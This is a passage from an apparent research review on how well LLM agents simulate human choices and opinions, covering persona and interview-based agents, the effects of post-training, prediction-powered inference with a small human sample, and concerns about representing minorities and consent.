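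In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) created variety among 1,000 agents by giving each the age, gender and test results of a real person, including measures of altruism, patience and attitude to risk. The agents then played the ultimatum game on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Without personas, responders accepted almost any offer above 20 coins out of 100. With personas based on measured traits, they accepted more often as offers rose towards 50, as people do. The better of two persona versions shrank the gap between their responses and the human data by 58% to 69%, depending on the model. For proposers, the gap shrank by only 14% to 33%. Kitadai and colleagues suggest that this is because responders only judge a fixed offer, while proposers have to anticipate the responder's reaction. The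 traits and the human game data came from different people, so the study can show that the agents became more realistic as a group but not that any individual agent did.

### Interviews help with opinions but not with games

Park and colleagues could compare each agent with the person it represented. Participants answered 177 questions from a national survey and played five economic games for real money, then repeated everything two weeks later. In the first version of the study, which used GPT-4o, the interview-based agents gave the same survey answer as the person 69% of the time. Participants repeated their own answers 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's headline result, 85%.

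That result does not extend to the games. The table shows the average error in predicting people's choices in the revised study, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method of prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.39 |
| Agent with interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| Agent with interview | 0.28 |
| Average human choice, predicted for everyone | 0.28 |
| Agent with demographic details | 0.27 |
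| The same person's choice two weeks apart | 0.21 |

Two-hour interviews did not make the agents better at predicting how individuals would play. The agents' average choices were also closer to those that earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves, but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. Most of the simulated societies described so far play games or bargain, so we can infer little from the 85% figure about how well they match people.

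A model that Park and colleagues trained on participants' own responses did somewhat better, with an error of 0.24, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer. It therefore represented the differences between people very poorly, even though it was the most accurate model of individuals in the games.

Short personas are no better for predicting individuals. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) gave models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire results, where available. This barely changed how well the models predicted that person's behaviour in psychology experiments, even in developmental studies, where age is known to matter.

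### Does post-training make agents less human?

Binz and colleagues used Psych-201, a collection of about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants, to measure the effect of post-training. They gave each model the transcript of an experimental session and recorded the probability it assigned to each response the participant made.

Base models, which have had no post-training, predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was small (a Cohen's d of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models). But among Qwen models the difference grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved. Greater certainty in the same answers cannot fully explain the loss, because the post-trained models' most likely answers were also right less often.

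In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for large models. Their benchmark tests how well a model predicts the way a group of people divided between the possible answers to a question. A model scores 100 for a perfect prediction and 0 if it does no better than assuming every answer was equally popular. If 80% of people chose the first of two answers, assuming an even split would be wrong by 30 percentage points. A prediction of 62% would be wrong by 18, which closes 40% of the gap and scores about 40. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, while the best base model scored 15.9.

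Post-training helped most on questions where people largely agreed and hurt on those where they were most divided. Hu and colleagues attributed an estimated 6.5-point gain to post-trained models' better understanding of the task, and a 1.7-point loss to the models spreading their predictions too narrowly.

The two studies probably disagree because they asked models for different things. Hu and colleagues had post-trained models state percentages, after finding that this worked much better than reading the models' internal probabilities. Binz and colleagues used the internal probabilities. An agent in a simulated society makes a single choice and does not estimate how a population would choose, so Binz and colleagues' test is closer to how most simulations work. A researcher could use SimBench's result by asking a model for the whole distribution, then drawing each agent's choice from it.

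Training a model on human behaviour can improve its predictions of people, but sometimes by less than ordinary post-training does. In Binz and colleagues' tests, Centaur, a Llama model trained on data from psychology experiments, predicted behaviour in unfamiliar tasks better than its base model did (Cohen's d = 0.28). It also improved on its base model on SimBench, but scored 8.5, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary post-trained version of Llama.

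In SimBench, models predicted stated opinions better than choices about risk or moral dilemmas, which also supports Park and colleagues' finding about games. Letting the models reason for longer made almost no difference.

### Matching results through a different process

Agents can match people's results without behaving as people do. Groups of GPT-4o agents, for example, gained as much from trading as human groups did, but through trades that people would seldom propose. Such differences in process matter most when conditions change. Suppose people reject a low offer because they are angry with the proposer, while agents reject it because low offers are usually rejected in their training text. Both might reject the same offers until the experimenter announces that a computer picked the offer at random. People would then no longer have that reason to reject it, but the agents might go on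 rejecting.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models cannot simulate people in situations too far from their training data. GPT-4's success with unpublished experiments counts against a strong version of this claim, although a new survey experiment may still resemble many old ones. Personality studies that Anthis and colleagues review give the critics some support, since models reproduced broad patterns in people's traits but did worse on individual questions.

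The setting can also determine what agents do, as Li and Tao would expect. Sreedhar and colleagues simulated a class with difficult assignments and strict penalties for late work. They had to give the student agents a private room to talk in before cheating could emerge. A researcher who had not thought of cheating might have left out the room and concluded that the late policy was safe. In another simulation, about returning shopping trolleys, agents behaved like people in a hurry or in bad weather only if the prompt hinted at what was at stake.

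### Correcting a large simulation with a small human sample

Researchers can study both agents and people. *Large Language Models* recommends collecting at least some human responses, so that simulated ones amplify the human data instead of replacing them. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* also calls outright replacement unreliable and studies designs that use model predictions in another role. The small human samples that Vaccaro and Curhan suggest for negotiation research would serve the same purpose.

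One method is prediction-powered inference. Suppose researchers want to know the average offer in the ultimatum game among the residents of a city. They have a model predict the offers of 10,000 randomly chosen residents from their profiles. Another 100 randomly chosen residents actually play, and the model predicts their offers too, without seeing them. The researchers take the average of the 10,000 predictions and add the average error among the 100 players:

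$$\hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-f_i).$$

Here $f$ is a prediction, $y$ is a real offer, $N$ is 10,000 and $n$ is 100. If the model predicts 8 points too much on average, the first term will be about 8 points too high and the second will be about −8. The estimate is therefore right on average, however biased the model is. Its variance is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y-f)}{n}.$$

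With 10,000 predictions, the first part is tiny, so precision depends almost entirely on the second, which is small if the model makes roughly the same error for everyone.

In this invented example, real offers average 40 points, with a variance of 400 (a standard deviation of 20). Each sample has the correct average, which keeps the comparison simple.

| | 100 people alone | With useful predictions | With misleading predictions |
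|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | – | 48 | 48 |
| Average error (real minus predicted) | – | −8 | −8 |
| Variance of predictions | – | 300 | 300 |
| Variance of errors | – | 100 | 700 |
| Estimated average offer | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Variance of the estimate | 4.00 | 1.03 | 7.03 |
| 95% margin of error | ±3.9 | ±2.0 | ±5.2 |
| Number of people who would give the same precision | 100 | 388 | 57 |

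Both sets of predictions are 8 points too high on average. The useful ones are high for generous people and low for stingy ones, so subtracting them from the real offers removes most of the variation. The misleading ones vary just as much but are unrelated to what each person offers. Subtracting them adds their variance to that of the offers (400 + 300 = 700), so the researchers would have done better to ignore them. Using the 10,000 predictions alone would be even worse, because the average would be 48, which is 8 points too high, with a margin of error of only 0.3 points.

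Researchers can protect themselves by multiplying every prediction by a weight, which they estimate from the human sample. A weight of zero leaves just the human average, so misleading predictions then do little harm. With the best weight and a very large number of predictions, $n$ people are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

people, where $r$ is the correlation between predictions and real responses. A correlation of 0.87 makes 100 people worth about 400, but a correlation of 0.5 makes them worth only 133.

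This is discouraging for economic games, where Park and colleagues' agents predicted individual choices no better than the average human choice did. Predictions might do more to reduce the number of participants needed in a study that varies the situation as well as the person, because models seem better at predicting the effect of a changed scenario than the differences between people.

The method needs more human participants when they interact. If four people play a public goods game together, their choices affect one another, so the group counts as one case. A hundred participants then provide only 25 measurements of the simulation's error, each from comparing a real group with a simulated version of it. The correction also applies only to the population and conditions that the human sample represents, so it cannot fix a forecast about a policy that nobody has yet tried on people.

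### Speaking for people who were not asked

A correction that works for a whole city may still misrepresent a minority. If five of the 100 players belong to a small religious community, the model's errors about that community hardly affect the average. In SimBench, accuracy fell when models had to answer for a specific group instead of the general population. The drop was largest, at 9.9 points, for groups defined by how religious they were, and only 1.2 points for groups defined by gender. This test used the questions on which groups differ most, so the drop may be smaller on other questions.

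Li and colleagues call it "epistemic harm" when a generic portrait of people replaces their own knowledge. In their example, agents representing rural residents, coastal residents, low-income renters and urban planners discuss compulsory flood insurance. The agents agree on a subsidy, citing "equity" and "resilience", but never mention renters who might lose their homes or residents who live off the land. Officials could mistake this agreement for a compromise that the affected people had accepted.

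Li and colleagues object that models generalise about groups without knowing how beliefs vary with combinations of age, race and class. Defenders of simulation can reply that all social research generalises about groups, but the objection is not to generalising itself. Better information can reduce the unfairness between groups. In Park and colleagues' study, adding interviews and survey answers cut the gap in accuracy between political groups from 7.9 to 5.2 percentage points, the same as the gap in how consistently the groups repeated their own answers. For religious attendance, however, the gap in accuracy grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

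Another reply is that ordinary research already leaves many people out, because representative samples are difficult and expensive to recruit. Anthis and colleagues hope that simulation can reduce both the difficulty and the expense, and for some groups the alternative may be no evidence at all. But when researchers have rarely studied a group, they also have little data to check its agents against. The attempt to simulate six small-scale societies showed how badly profiles from the web can misrepresent people.

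Even perfect accuracy would not be enough to justify replacing people with agents. Hu and colleagues warn that doing so could take away marginalised communities' chance to influence decisions that affect them. A resident at a public meeting can reject the question, raise a problem that the organisers missed or refuse to take part. An agent can reproduce such behaviour, but that does not give the resident a say in the decision.

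Consent is a related difficulty, because individuals can consent to agents based on their own interviews, but nobody can consent on behalf of all low-income renters. Park and colleagues' participants agreed to academic use of their data. The researchers have not released the interviews or the agents, and they rule out commercial use. Three of them have since co-founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour.

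*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) concludes that models can complement human participants but cannot replace them. In a consultation on flood insurance, for example, officials could use agents to find confusing questions and overlooked options before the meeting. They would then ask residents the improved questions and base the decision on their answers.
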